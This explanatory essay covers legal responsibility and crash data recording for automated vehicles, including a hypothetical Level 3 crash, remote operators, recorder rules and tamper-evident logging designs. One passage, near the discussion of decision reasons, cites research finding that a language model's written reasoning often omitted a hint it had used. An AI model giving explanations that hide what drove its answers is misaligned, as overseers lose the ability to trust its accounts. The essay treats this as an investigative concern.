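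German law has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, with a person overseeing them from a control room. The law requires a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person and able to intervene in an emergency, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*. The vehicle must notify the supervisor immediately if any of its functions are impaired, and the supervisor must be able to deactivate it at any time (Library of Congress, 2021).

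A supervisor is poorly placed to answer for the whole system because they can stop a vehicle but not redesign it, and they depend on it to report its own faults. If the car's software misjudges a pedestrian with complete confidence, it would report nothing. German law reduces this problem by giving the manufacturer its own duties and by keeping the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or operating company, liable to victims without proof of fault. The German parliament's research service, in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), praises that arrangement for protecting victims but says the main challenge is still to settle responsibility between insurers and manufacturers.

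The European Union's 2022 rules on approving fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to manage the safety of the driving system throughout its life. A manufacturer that sends out new software every month can't treat most of its work as finished when the car leaves the factory, as ordinary car makers once could. The rules leave each country to decide who counts as the driver. As of May 2026, manufacturers could still get EU-wide approval for Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500.

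In the United States, each state decides who answers for a traffic violation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has let officers send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department also issues the permits the company needs. California counts a company that installs its driving system in another company's car as a manufacturer, so the notice goes to Waymo, which can change the software, and not to Jaguar, which built the car.

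A 2017 Texas law instead treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for purposes of traffic law while the system is engaged. For a robotaxi company, the result is much the same as under California's rule. The law's effect is less clear for someone who buys a car with such a system built in, because the buyer might own the system without having any control over it.

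### Four seconds before a collision

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 70 mph on a motorway while the woman in the driving seat watches a film on the built-in screen. A van has stopped ahead. She takes the wheel four seconds before the collision, but the car hits the van and kills the van's driver.

At that speed the car covers about 125 metres in four seconds. Britain's Highway Code gives 75 metres as the typical braking distance, which leaves 50 metres, or about 1.6 seconds, for her to look up, understand the situation and press the brake. An alert driver could do that in time, but somebody absorbed in a film probably could not. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems require a car to allow at least ten seconds for a handover. So either the car had already been signalling her to take over, or it signalled too late, or she noticed the danger herself.

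Once the British act is in force, the self-driving entity would answer for the driving before she took over and for issuing any demand too late. She would answer for her own driving in the last four seconds, but would be immune if a careful and competent driver in her position could have done no better. If the car had issued the demand 14 seconds before the collision and given her ten seconds to respond, she would have lost her immunity when that period ended, unless the car then failed to deal safely with the unanswered demand. On a literal reading of the act, she would also lose it if she had taken over within the ten seconds but crashed just after they ended. Even without immunity, prosecutors would still have to prove the offence. The record must therefore show when the car issued the demand, how long it gave her and when she took control.

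She would need that record because a defendant who claims the immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence of both is in the car, and the company that may be to blame for the death could be the only one able to read it.

Under German law she was the driver throughout, so the investigation would start with her. She would argue that the law allowed her to look away and that she responded without delay. The times of the car's demand and her takeover are again essential, as is what was visible through the windscreen, because she had to react to obvious trouble even if the car had not asked her to. The victim's family could claim compensation from the keeper whether or not she was at fault. Such cases may stay rare in Germany, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop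 their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and weak demand.

Under the EU's approval rules, the manufacturer would also face questions about when the software detected the van and why it did not brake or request help sooner. Answering them requires the sensor data and the software version as well as the time of the handover.

California's vehicle code counts the person in the driver's seat as the operator even while the system is driving, so that person would be the obvious one to prosecute there. The notice to the manufacturer works best when the car is empty. In Texas, the system's owner would answer for any violation before the handover and the person in the driver's seat for any violation after it, so who answers would depend on when the system disengaged. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so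 they can't leave out such a crash because the system disengaged just before it.

A recorder that stored only who was driving at the moment of impact would be accurate, but it would make the human driver look responsible under all of these laws. She would become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

### Remote operators and suppliers

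Control of a car can pass to a remote operator whom no witness at the scene can see. Tesla has reported three crashes of its robotaxis in Texas while an employee was controlling them remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that each began with a car that needed help. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 a remotely driven car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026 a remote operator helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston drove it across a grassy slope into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

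These collisions were minor, and they can't show how risky remote driving is. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but successful interventions would never appear there. Tesla has not disclosed how many there are.

The reports show how easily it can become unclear who answers for a crash. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that a safety monitor was sitting behind the wheel in the first two crashes. Tesla did not mark the driver as remote in either report, and it withheld its written accounts of the crashes as confidential until May 2026. Until then, an outsider could easily have blamed the software, or the monitor who had asked for help. In the Houston report, Tesla listed a remote driver but also wrote that the driving system "was being supported remotely". Under the Texas rule,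 whether the system was still engaged while a person steered could matter a great deal.

Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the car, and that the car's software can accept or reject their suggestions. A specially trained team can move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but Waymo said the team had never done so outside training. The British government makes a similar distinction between remote assistance, where the system keeps final responsibility for the driving, and remote driving, where a person steers or brakes. The distinction is useful but not always clear. If an adviser tells the car that a child's coat on the road is a plastic bag, the software may still choose the path, but the adviser has contributed to whatever happens next. The record therefore needs to include the advice and what the software did with it.

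A remote operator's employer should answer for a crash, because the operator sees the road through cameras and a mobile connection that may lag, and has no say over how many cars they look after or how long their shift is. The operator should still be responsible for recklessness, as any driver would be.

Having many suppliers can also obscure who must answer for a crash. One company may build the car, another the sensors and a third the software, while contractors clean the vehicles and staff the control room. The Department for Transport expects British operators to contract out maintenance, data management and perhaps remote operations, but intends them to keep the ultimate legal responsibility for overseeing journeys. Even so, the licensed operator may be unable to find out what happened, because a contractor may hold the control-room recordings and a software supplier may treat its code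 as a trade secret. A regulator can refuse a licence until the operator's contracts give it access to both. If access is left until after a fatal crash, a supplier that expects to be sued has good reason to refuse it.

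## Deciding what the system must record

A contract that gives investigators access to a supplier's records is of little use if the car never recorded what they need. Developers log huge amounts of data during testing, as Uber did in Tempe, but a car on sale will keep only what its maker finds useful or the law requires. Regulators have therefore had to list the data that cars must keep.

### Why an ordinary crash recorder is not enough

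Most new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and seat belt use. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that an EDR typically records only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so it may save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Chen and Hynd work for TRL, a transport research company that the British government hired to advise on recorders for automated cars.

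A car can hit a pedestrian without triggering its crash recorder. Besides airbag deployment, a common trigger is a change of 8 km/h in the car's speed within 150 milliseconds. By a rough calculation, hitting a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows a two-tonne car by less than 2 km/h. Emergency braking takes off about another 5 km/h in that time, so the total falls short of the trigger. A bonnet that pops up to cushion the pedestrian can also trigger the recorder, but many cars do not have one.

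An EDR is also a poor guide to who was driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which sets international requirements for EDRs, leaves out information about the driver, as well as the location, date and time. That protects privacy and does little harm when a human was certainly driving. But if the Level 3 car hits a stopped van four seconds after the woman in the driving seat takes over, an ordinary EDR might show that the brakes came on without showing whether she or the software applied them.

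### Flags and detailed data

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is meant to fill both gaps. It keeps two layers of data. The first is a set of flags, short time-stamped entries that record when the automated driving system switched on, prompted a human to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. The second is time-series data, a rapid sequence of measurements of the car's motion, the state of its systems and its surroundings, taken around a triggering event such as a collision.

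To save what happened before a trigger, the recorder must always keep the last few seconds of data in temporary memory, discarding the oldest data as new data arrives. When the trigger occurs, the recorder copies that data to permanent storage and records for a few more seconds. It loses the detailed data from all other times, so choosing the trigger matters as much as choosing what to measure.

In the van crash, the flags would show when the car demanded a takeover and when the woman responded. The time-series data could show when the software detected the van and whether it tried to brake. Chen and Hynd write that a record of the automated system being in control would establish that the company, rather than the user-in-charge, is legally liable. Such a record could help clear the woman, but it can't establish the company's liability by itself, because a court might still have to decide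 whether the company had done anything wrong.

### The European list

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the recording rules for fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles and robotaxis. Level 3 lane-keeping systems come under a separate UN regulation with its own DSSAD requirements. The Commission's list has 17 occurrences, which a vehicle must record whenever its automated system is active:

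| Subject | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Control | System activated or restarted; system deactivated |
| Remote help | Car sends a request to a remote operator; operator sends a request or input |
| Emergencies | Emergency operation starts; emergency operation ends |
| Collisions | Car detects a collision; EDR receives a trigger |
| Safe stops | Car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely; car reaches a safe stopped state |
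| Faults | Automated system fails; another part of the vehicle fails |
| Lane changes | Lane change starts, ends or is abandoned; intentional lane crossing starts or ends |

Each entry must give the type of occurrence, the reason for it "as appropriate", the date, the GPS position and the time. The software version that was running must also be identifiable. The time is in whole seconds and may be wrong by one second either way, which limits how precisely anyone can reconstruct a crash. If several things happen within the same second, the record must at least show their order.

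The car has to record the start and end of a routine lane change only if an emergency operation, a collision, an abandoned lane change or an EDR trigger follows within 30 seconds. The data must survive an impact as severe as a standard crash test and remain readable if the main power fails. The manufacturer must also protect it against manipulation.

Someone reading the EDR must also be able to retrieve the flags from at least the last 30 seconds before it triggered or, if there are none in that period, the time when the automated system last switched on or off. This extract gives times relative to the trigger instead of the date and clock time, so it helps show who was driving without identifying the vehicle or its owner. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking in March but left the list unchanged.

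A recorder built to this list would have recorded little about the Tempe crash. It would have shown that Uber's system had been driving for 19 minutes, which software version it was running and whether it detected the collision. It might also have shown an emergency operation starting about a second before the collision, if Uber counted the one-second hold on braking as part of that operation. The list requires no data about what the car detected around it, so the record would not have shown the system repeatedly relabelling Herzberg, and investigators would have learned that the car reacted late but not why.

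The recommended capacity is also small. A footnote suggests room for 2,500 timestamps, to correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. That may be enough for a shuttle on a quiet fixed route, but a robotaxi that logged 100 entries a day would fill the memory in 25 days and then start overwriting the oldest entries. A passenger who consulted a lawyer two months after an injury could find the record gone, unless someone had already copied it. The regulation says overwriting must respect any requirements on data availability, so a government could insist on a longer period.

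Storage cost is a weak reason for such a low figure. If each entry takes 100 bytes, 2,500 entries take 250 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Storing 100 times as many would take only 25 megabytes.

### The draft UN regulation

Draft UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems contains a much fuller list. WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules for much of the world, voted for the draft in June 2026. UN News (2026) reported that major markets including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States supported it, and that it should enter into force in roughly a month.

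The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on July 30, giving the countries in its 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. A country that objects will not be bound by it, and a country that accepts it can still decline to apply it from that date. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement, but WP.29 has prepared a parallel text for countries like it, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

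The draft puts its detailed recording requirements in an annex. The working group based them on guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. The recorder must flag when the automated system is switched on or off, when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and how it responds when it can't continue. During a triggering event, the recorder must also save time-series data on the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

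The biggest addition is visual images. In April 2026, the draft still left blank whether they were mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records the correction, which made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it.

In Tempe, that window would have opened before the radar first detected Herzberg. Pictures alone could still have misled people, as the forward camera's footage misled the police chief. Data on the objects the car detected would have corrected his mistake, so the definition of "detected objects" that the working group approved in February 2026 may matter as much as the cameras.

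In the van crash, the pictures would not cover a takeover demand made 14 seconds before impact. The flags would still record it, unless the recorder had overwritten them.

China already has a mandatory national standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. Like the UN draft, it combines entries for single moments with more detailed data around a collision. China is also writing a wider regulation on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that this regulation was based on the UN text but had additional and more detailed provisions.

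IEEE 1616.1, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2023, covers the same kind of recorder but is voluntary unless a law or contract requires manufacturers to follow it. Such standards can still help make data from different manufacturers readable with the same tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes UN guidance that requires a publicly available standard for retrieving the data and recommends an internationally recognised one.

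### How often to measure

Regulators and industry have argued over how often a recorder should take measurements. In March 2026 the UN working group chose ten measurements a second rather than two for the next version of the EDR rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that regulators wanted the extra detail to reconstruct accidents, while industry objected to the burden of implementing the higher rate. The decision covered only the EDR, but the same considerations apply to the DSSAD.

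At 70 mph, a car travels nearly 16 metres between measurements taken twice a second, but only about 3 metres between measurements taken ten times a second. Uber's software registered a collision course 1.2 seconds before impact, enough time for two or three measurements at the slower rate and about twelve at the faster one. The faster rate needs little storage, since 50 four-byte measurements taken ten times a second for 14 seconds fill only 28 kilobytes. Redesigning and testing the recorder is probably the larger burden, but that is a better reason to give manufacturers time than to settle for the slower rate.

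### Whether to record near misses

Near misses could reveal a dangerous fault before it kills anyone. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, designed a data protocol partly so that developers could detect, record and investigate near misses (ITU, 2022). The European list of events to record covers some of them, because it includes emergency operations, but the recorder saves only a flag showing that the event occurred.

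GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* shows that in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision. In the simplest case, this is the distance to an object divided by the car's approach speed. A car closing on a cyclist 15 metres ahead at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The threshold is hard to choose. A car approaching a queue at a red light at 30 km/h is three seconds from hitting the last vehicle when it is 25 metres away, which is normal, so a three-second trigger would save a record at almost every busy junction. A very short threshold would miss many frightening incidents.

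The working group deferred near misses to a second phase. In March 2026 it still had to clarify what counts as one and how recording them would improve safety.

Industry raised a similar problem with triggers for lorries and buses. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, which represent the world's vehicle manufacturers and Europe's parts suppliers, argued that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and would trigger too often for a recorder to keep months of detailed data. They preferred to rely on a detected collision, together with either an optional trigger from the airbag system or a new independent one. Their concern is legitimate, because many false alarms can erase the record of a real crash in a recorder that overwrites its oldest data.

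Another weakness of a time-to-collision trigger is that it depends on the car's own perception, which may be what went wrong. If Herzberg had jumped clear at the last moment, Uber's system would have had barely a second to recognise a near miss. A car that never detects a cyclist will record nothing, however close it comes.

One alternative is to log continuously what the car detects, without saving pictures. If the car tracks 50 objects, stores 50 bytes about each and updates them ten times a second, the log would take up about 1.8 gigabytes over a 20-hour working day. If a cyclist reported a close pass, an investigator could check whether the car had detected anyone there. But the log would also reduce privacy by showing where the car had been all day and how people had moved around it. Keeping the log for only a short time would reduce that problem, though the cyclist would then have to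 complain quickly.

### How clear the pictures should be

In late June 2026, after WP.29's vote, experts were still debating what resolution the required pictures should have, according to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), the description of a talk by TRL's Chen. The pictures are meant to let an investigator understand the scene and judge whether the car obeyed traffic rules, not to reproduce everything the driving system sensed. Higher resolution makes signs, lane markings and hazards easier to read, but darkness, rain and motion blur can still make a high-resolution picture unclear.

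The table below estimates the storage needed for one 14-second event, using assumed settings because nobody has yet agreed on the real ones. It also assumes that the recorder compresses each frame separately and that each camera has a 100-degree field of view. The last column shows how tall an adult would appear in the picture when standing 75 metres away, the typical braking distance at 70 mph.

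| Cameras | Resolution | Frames per second | Size of each frame | Storage per event | Height of an adult at 75 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 × 480 | 5 | 50 KB | 3.5 MB | 8 pixels |
| 4 | 1920 × 1080 | 10 | 500 KB | 280 MB | 25 pixels |
| 8 | 3840 × 2160 | 30 | 2 MB | 6.7 GB | 50 pixels |

An investigator could easily mistake an eight-pixel figure for a post. The middle setting looks practical, since 50 saved events would take 14 gigabytes, about as much as a few films, while the highest setting would take more than 330. Video compression could make the files much smaller, but it tends to blur small moving objects, which are often what an investigator needs to see.

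After the vote, CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warned that excessive data requirements could raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle design and delay compliance. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, represents companies that would bear some of those costs. The warning has some merit for the highest setting, especially if a fleet uploads every event, but very little for flags and basic measurements.

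### Surviving a fire

The working group also failed to agree in February 2026 on whether the storage should resist fire. The European list requires data to survive an impact but does not mention fire. A severe crash can ignite a battery or fuel tank, so the record could be lost in cases where no witness survives. Aircraft recorders have to withstand fire for this reason. But fire-resistant storage would add cost and weight to every car, and very few cars burn.

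The UN guidance lets manufacturers store data off the vehicle, which is another way to protect it. But a crash can cut the car's power or mobile connection before the last few seconds of data have been sent. A sensible compromise would be to fireproof a small memory for the flags and measurements and leave the pictures in ordinary storage.

### Recording the reasons for a decision

All these lists cover what happened. Alan Winfield, who helped write the British robot rules of 2010, and Marina Jirotka also wanted to know why it happened. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), they proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and so to establish who was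 responsible. The word "ethical" refers to this purpose, as the box does no moral reasoning itself.

They and their colleagues published a draft standard in 2022 for social robots, such as those that keep people company. It covers sensors, actuators and control decisions, and is meant to help people investigate near misses as well as accidents. It is more ambitious than the European list because it includes the robot's decisions along with the events that followed.

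A decision log explains a great deal when people wrote the rules behind the decisions. A log entry showing that Uber's one-second hold had begun would lead an investigator to the relevant code, and then to the engineers who could explain it. A learned driving model may have no such rule to find. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) describes "end-to-end" systems, in which one large machine learning model takes in sensor data and produces the signals that control the car. The description concerns driver assistance, but developers also use this approach for automated driving.

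Such a model does not have to label an object as a bicycle or predict its path as a separate step, so a recorder may have no list of detected objects to save. Developers can train the model to produce one as an extra output, but the model may not have relied on that output when it steered. The "reason" field in the European list might record that the car stopped because a sensor failed, but it could not show why a model with working sensors drove on. The European Commission submitted a proposal on end-to-end systems to the working group in March 2025.

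Engineers can investigate a learned model by experiment. If they have the exact software version and all the original sensor data, including any radar or laser measurements the model used, they can run the model again and change one thing at a time. They might remove the bicycle from the scene, for example, and see whether the car now brakes for the pedestrian. This can identify what made a difference, even if nobody can find a reason by inspecting the model itself. Fourteen seconds of compressed pictures chosen for human viewers may not be enough for these experiments, so investigators could still depend on whatever else the company kept.

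Another approach is to have the model record reasons for its decisions as it drives. Alpamayo-R1, a driving model Nvidia introduced in 2025, produces a short written explanation along with its planned path. Nvidia trained it further to make the two more consistent, because a model can produce a sensible explanation and then plan a path that doesn't match it.

Even an explanation that matches the action may leave out what caused it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the company's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to change its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A driving model might do better or worse, but an investigator should still treat its written explanation like a driver's statement after a crash, and check it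 by rerunning the software.

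## Making the record tamper-evident

Rerunning the driving software proves little if somebody has altered the data that investigators feed into it. Employees of the company behind the car are best placed to alter that data, because they hold the record and the tools to read it. They may also have a reason to, since the record could show that their software killed someone. In Tempe, the NTSB had to rely on Uber to learn how the software had classified Herzberg.

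Other people may also want to change a record, such as an owner who wants to hide that he ignored a safety update. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (Mayer, 2026) cites research on manipulating the EDRs in ordinary cars. But the manufacturer can change a record more easily than an owner can, because it designed the security that an owner would have to break.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles address manipulation of stored data in one sentence, which requires "adequate protection against manipulation", "for example by way of an anti-tampering design". It prescribes no cryptographic method, and the European Commission left it unchanged when it amended the rules in March 2026. Another clause requires protection against unauthorised access, but a manufacturer's access to its own recorder is normally authorised. A recorder whose data only the manufacturer can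 alter could therefore probably satisfy both clauses.

There is a reasonable case for not naming a cryptographic method in a rule, because methods can become insecure. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper by the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, listed DES and SHA-1 among the algorithms its design could use, and researchers have since broken both. A vehicle rule that had copied that list would now require weak security. But a rule could instead require that an outsider be able to detect any later change to the record, including one made by the manufacturer.

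A tamper-evident record makes changes and deletions detectable but does not prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptography can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

### Chaining the entries together

In another version of the Level 3 crash, the car again hits a stopped van four seconds after the woman in the driving seat takes the wheel, but it asked her to take over only five seconds before the collision, which was far too late. Someone at the company who wanted the log to show that the demand came 14 seconds before the collision would only have to change 18:31:15 to 18:31:06. Her ten seconds to respond would then appear to have run out just as she took the wheel, and in Britain she could lose her immunity.

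A hash chain makes that edit visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. In a chain, the recorder calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

The table uses a toy hash that anyone can check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the seconds from the entry's time, and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 3.

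| Entry | Time | Event | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:02:40 | System switched on, software version 7.2 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 18:31:15 | Takeover demand, ten seconds allowed | 42 | 33 |
| 3 | 18:31:16 | Driver takes the wheel | 10 | 47 |
| 4 | 18:31:20 | Collision detected | 90 | 49 |

Changing one recorded time changes every hash from that entry onwards, so anybody who noted the final hash, 90, would know that the log had changed. The toy version is still easy to alter undetected because many different entries produce the same two-digit hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same one.

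The chain can also protect data that is too large to put in it. The 560 pictures that four cameras might save around a crash could fill 280 megabytes, but their hashes take up 18 kilobytes. If the recorder puts those hashes in the log, any picture that is later swapped for another will show a mismatch with its logged hash.

But the forger can recalculate all the later hashes in a tiny fraction of a second. The edited log then forms a valid chain ending in 49. A hash chain therefore protects against tampering by the log's owner only if the owner cannot produce new hashes at will, or if somebody else already knows the old ones.

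### Keys that the recorder erases

The usual way to stop someone recalculating is to use a secret key. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only a holder of the key can produce. If the recorder adds a tag to each entry, a forger without the key cannot make a valid tag for a false entry. But the recorder must hold the key to make the tags, so anyone who takes the recorder apart may find it.

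Bellare and Yee (2001), in work first released in 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey separately proposed much the same answer, which is to keep changing the key and destroy the old ones. After each entry, the recorder does this:

tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), then erase kᵢ

The first line makes the tag for entry i from the current key, kᵢ. The second hashes that key to get the next one. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover an earlier key, a property cryptographers call forward security.

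Suppose the wrecked car goes to the company's depot and a technician gets into the recorder. He finds four tagged entries and the fifth key, k₅. He can delete entries but can't replace them, because their keys are no longer in the car. To move the takeover demand, for example, he would need new tags for entries 2, 3 and 4.

An intruder who has k₅ can still use it to add a false fifth entry. Schneier and Kelsey's design deals with this by having the machine write a closing entry and erase its last key. A car's recorder could do the same once the collision and any further impacts are over. A break-in during the brief moment between writing an entry and erasing its key would also expose that entry.

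Someone outside the car has to keep the first key to check the tags, and anyone with that key can calculate every later one. Schneier and Kelsey had in mind cases such as a bank checking an electronic wallet that a customer carries, where the bank is trustworthy and the customer may not be. If a car manufacturer kept the first key, it could forge the entire log, including the tags. So a regulator or another independent body has to hold the key, and the manufacturer must never have a copy.

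Digital signatures avoid some of this difficulty because the key used to check a signature cannot be used to create one. In a message reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses signatures and calls it far more practical. The recorder would still have to generate its signing keys internally so that no copy existed at the factory.

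### Proving one entry without handing over the rest

To check a tag on a chain, an investigator needs all the entries leading up to it. For a log of a million 100-byte entries, that is about 100 megabytes of data, which could reveal months of somebody's journeys even if the investigator is only asking about one takeover demand.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records, which suits the van crash:

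a₁ = H(e₁), a₂ = H(e₂), a₃ = H(e₃), a₄ = H(e₄)

b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄)

r = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)

The single hash at the top, r, is the root, and changing any entry changes it. To prove that the takeover demand is in the log, the company hands over entry 2 with two hashes, a₁ and b₂. The investigator hashes the entry to get a₂, combines it with a₁ to get b₁, combines that with b₂, and checks that the result equals r. She learns nothing else about the journey, except what she could find by guessing the contents of other entries and testing her guesses against those two hashes.

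This is an inclusion proof, and it grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* presents a version called a history tree, designed for cases where clients don't trust a company to keep its log honestly. The company must be able to prove that an entry is still in the log and that today's log extends the one it showed before. In the van example, someone who received b₁ as the root when the log had only two entries can later ask for b₂, combine it with b₁, and compare the result with the new root. If the company had changed entry 1 or 2 in the meantime, the roots would not match.

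In benchmarks, Crosby and Wallach's system recorded more than 1,750 events a second and handled more than 8,000 audits a second, which is fast enough for the short entries that current rules require. They also stressed that someone has to do the audits. A regulator that collected roots but never asked for a proof would repeat Uber's mistake with Vasquez's cabin recordings.

### Signing the root and lodging it elsewhere

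The company can sign each root with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signed root ties the company to that version of the log, because the company can't plausibly claim later that somebody else produced the root. But the company can still sign a different root for another version.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a prototype tamper-evident log for decisions about whether to allow AI requests. The prototype groups records into batches and, for each batch, signs a statement containing the batch's root, the number of records, the period they cover and the hash of the previous statement. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds on a fast desktop-class chip, and checking an inclusion proof took about 4 microseconds. Anyone checking the signatures has to obtain the public key independently, because a forger could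 supply a key that matches the forged records.

Beshane states that without an outside witness, whoever controls the signing key can still keep two versions of the history, go back to an older copy, or leave out records before sealing a batch. Anchoring addresses most of this by lodging the log's latest hash or root with an outside party, so that the owner cannot later rewrite the log unnoticed.

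The best outside party to hold the root is one that would gain from exposing a change. An insurer facing a large claim has a motive to compare roots carefully, and a transport regulator has the authority to demand them. *AUDITA* proposes giving the same root to the machine's vendor, the software provider, the operator, the insurer and the regulator, so that all five would have to collude to replace it.

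Anchoring uses little bandwidth. A root with a typical signature takes about 100 bytes, so a million cars each sending one every minute would generate less than two megabytes a second in total. The recipient doesn't need the log entries, though it would learn when each car was running.

Cars could also anchor their logs to one another. Schneier and Kelsey described machines exchanging their latest hashes and writing them into each other's logs, so that a rewritten log would contradict the others. This adds little if one company runs every car in the exchange, but a company would find it much harder to alter a log undetected if its competitors' cars held the hashes.

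### Six attacks on the van log

| Attack | What the forger does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Moves the takeover demand to 18:31:06 | Hash chain: entry 2 no longer matches its hash |
| Deletion | Removes entry 2 | Hash chain: entry 3's hash doesn't follow from entry 1's |
| Cutting off the end | Removes entries 3 and 4 | An anchored root that covers them |
| Rewriting the whole chain | Edits entry 2 and recalculates every later hash | Forward-secure tags, if the forger lacks the old keys, or an anchored root |
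| Showing different logs | Gives police the edited log and the insurer the original | Comparing the signed roots |
| Never recording | Programs the recorder not to write entry 2 | Nothing in the log |

Removing entries from the end of a bare chain goes undetected because the remaining entries still fit together. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, produced the same result by crashing a database configured to report entries as saved before they reached the disk. Across five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the system had already announced, at least one in each run, and all five shortened chains passed verification.

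After a serious crash, investigators can't treat a missing closing entry as a sign of tampering, as they normally would, because the collision may have cut the recorder's power. Forward-secure tags can't distinguish a trimmed log from one that stopped by itself, because the tags on the surviving entries are genuine either way. Only a copy of a later hash, stored outside the car, can show that later entries existed.

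If a company shows police and the insurer different logs, they can detect it by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different signed roots for the same four entries prove that the company was dishonest. Publishing all roots in one place is simpler than relying on every recipient to contact the others.

A full recorder legitimately overwrites its oldest data, so the early part of every chain will eventually disappear. The recorder can keep the hash of the last entry it discarded and let the surviving chain start from there. A forger could exploit the overwriting by filling the memory with trivial events. At the recommended 2,500 entries, switching the system on or off every five seconds would erase everything older in about three and a half hours. The flood of entries would be obvious to anyone who read the log, and a larger memory would take longer to fill.

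No mechanism exposes an event that the recorder never wrote, because they all compare the log with a trace that an entry left earlier, such as a hash, a tag or a root. If the recorder never writes the takeover demand, there is no trace to compare. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the recorder would give the missing entry's number to the next thing it wrote. Kelsey's message includes the caveat that these logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Similarly, according to a draft internet standard that Shaw cites, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

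The remedy has to come from outside the log. In *AUDITA*'s design, each machine signs its messages and cites the ones it is acting on, so a citation can reveal that a message is missing. The display that showed the takeover demand could also keep its own entry, and a forger would then have to suppress both entries. That doesn't help if one manufacturer programmed both systems to omit the demand. Regulators can stage demands and collisions before approving a car and check that each appears in the log, but a manufacturer could program the car to recognize these tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that polluted less during emissions tests. Unannounced checks on cars in normal use would be harder to cheat.

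### The last minute before a crash

The newest entries in a crash log are the most important and the least likely to have left the car. If the car in the van crash anchors its log at the start of every minute, the root it sends at 18:31:00 covers only the entry showing that the system was on. The takeover demand, the driver's response and the collision all happen within the next 20 seconds, but the next root isn't due until 18:32:00.

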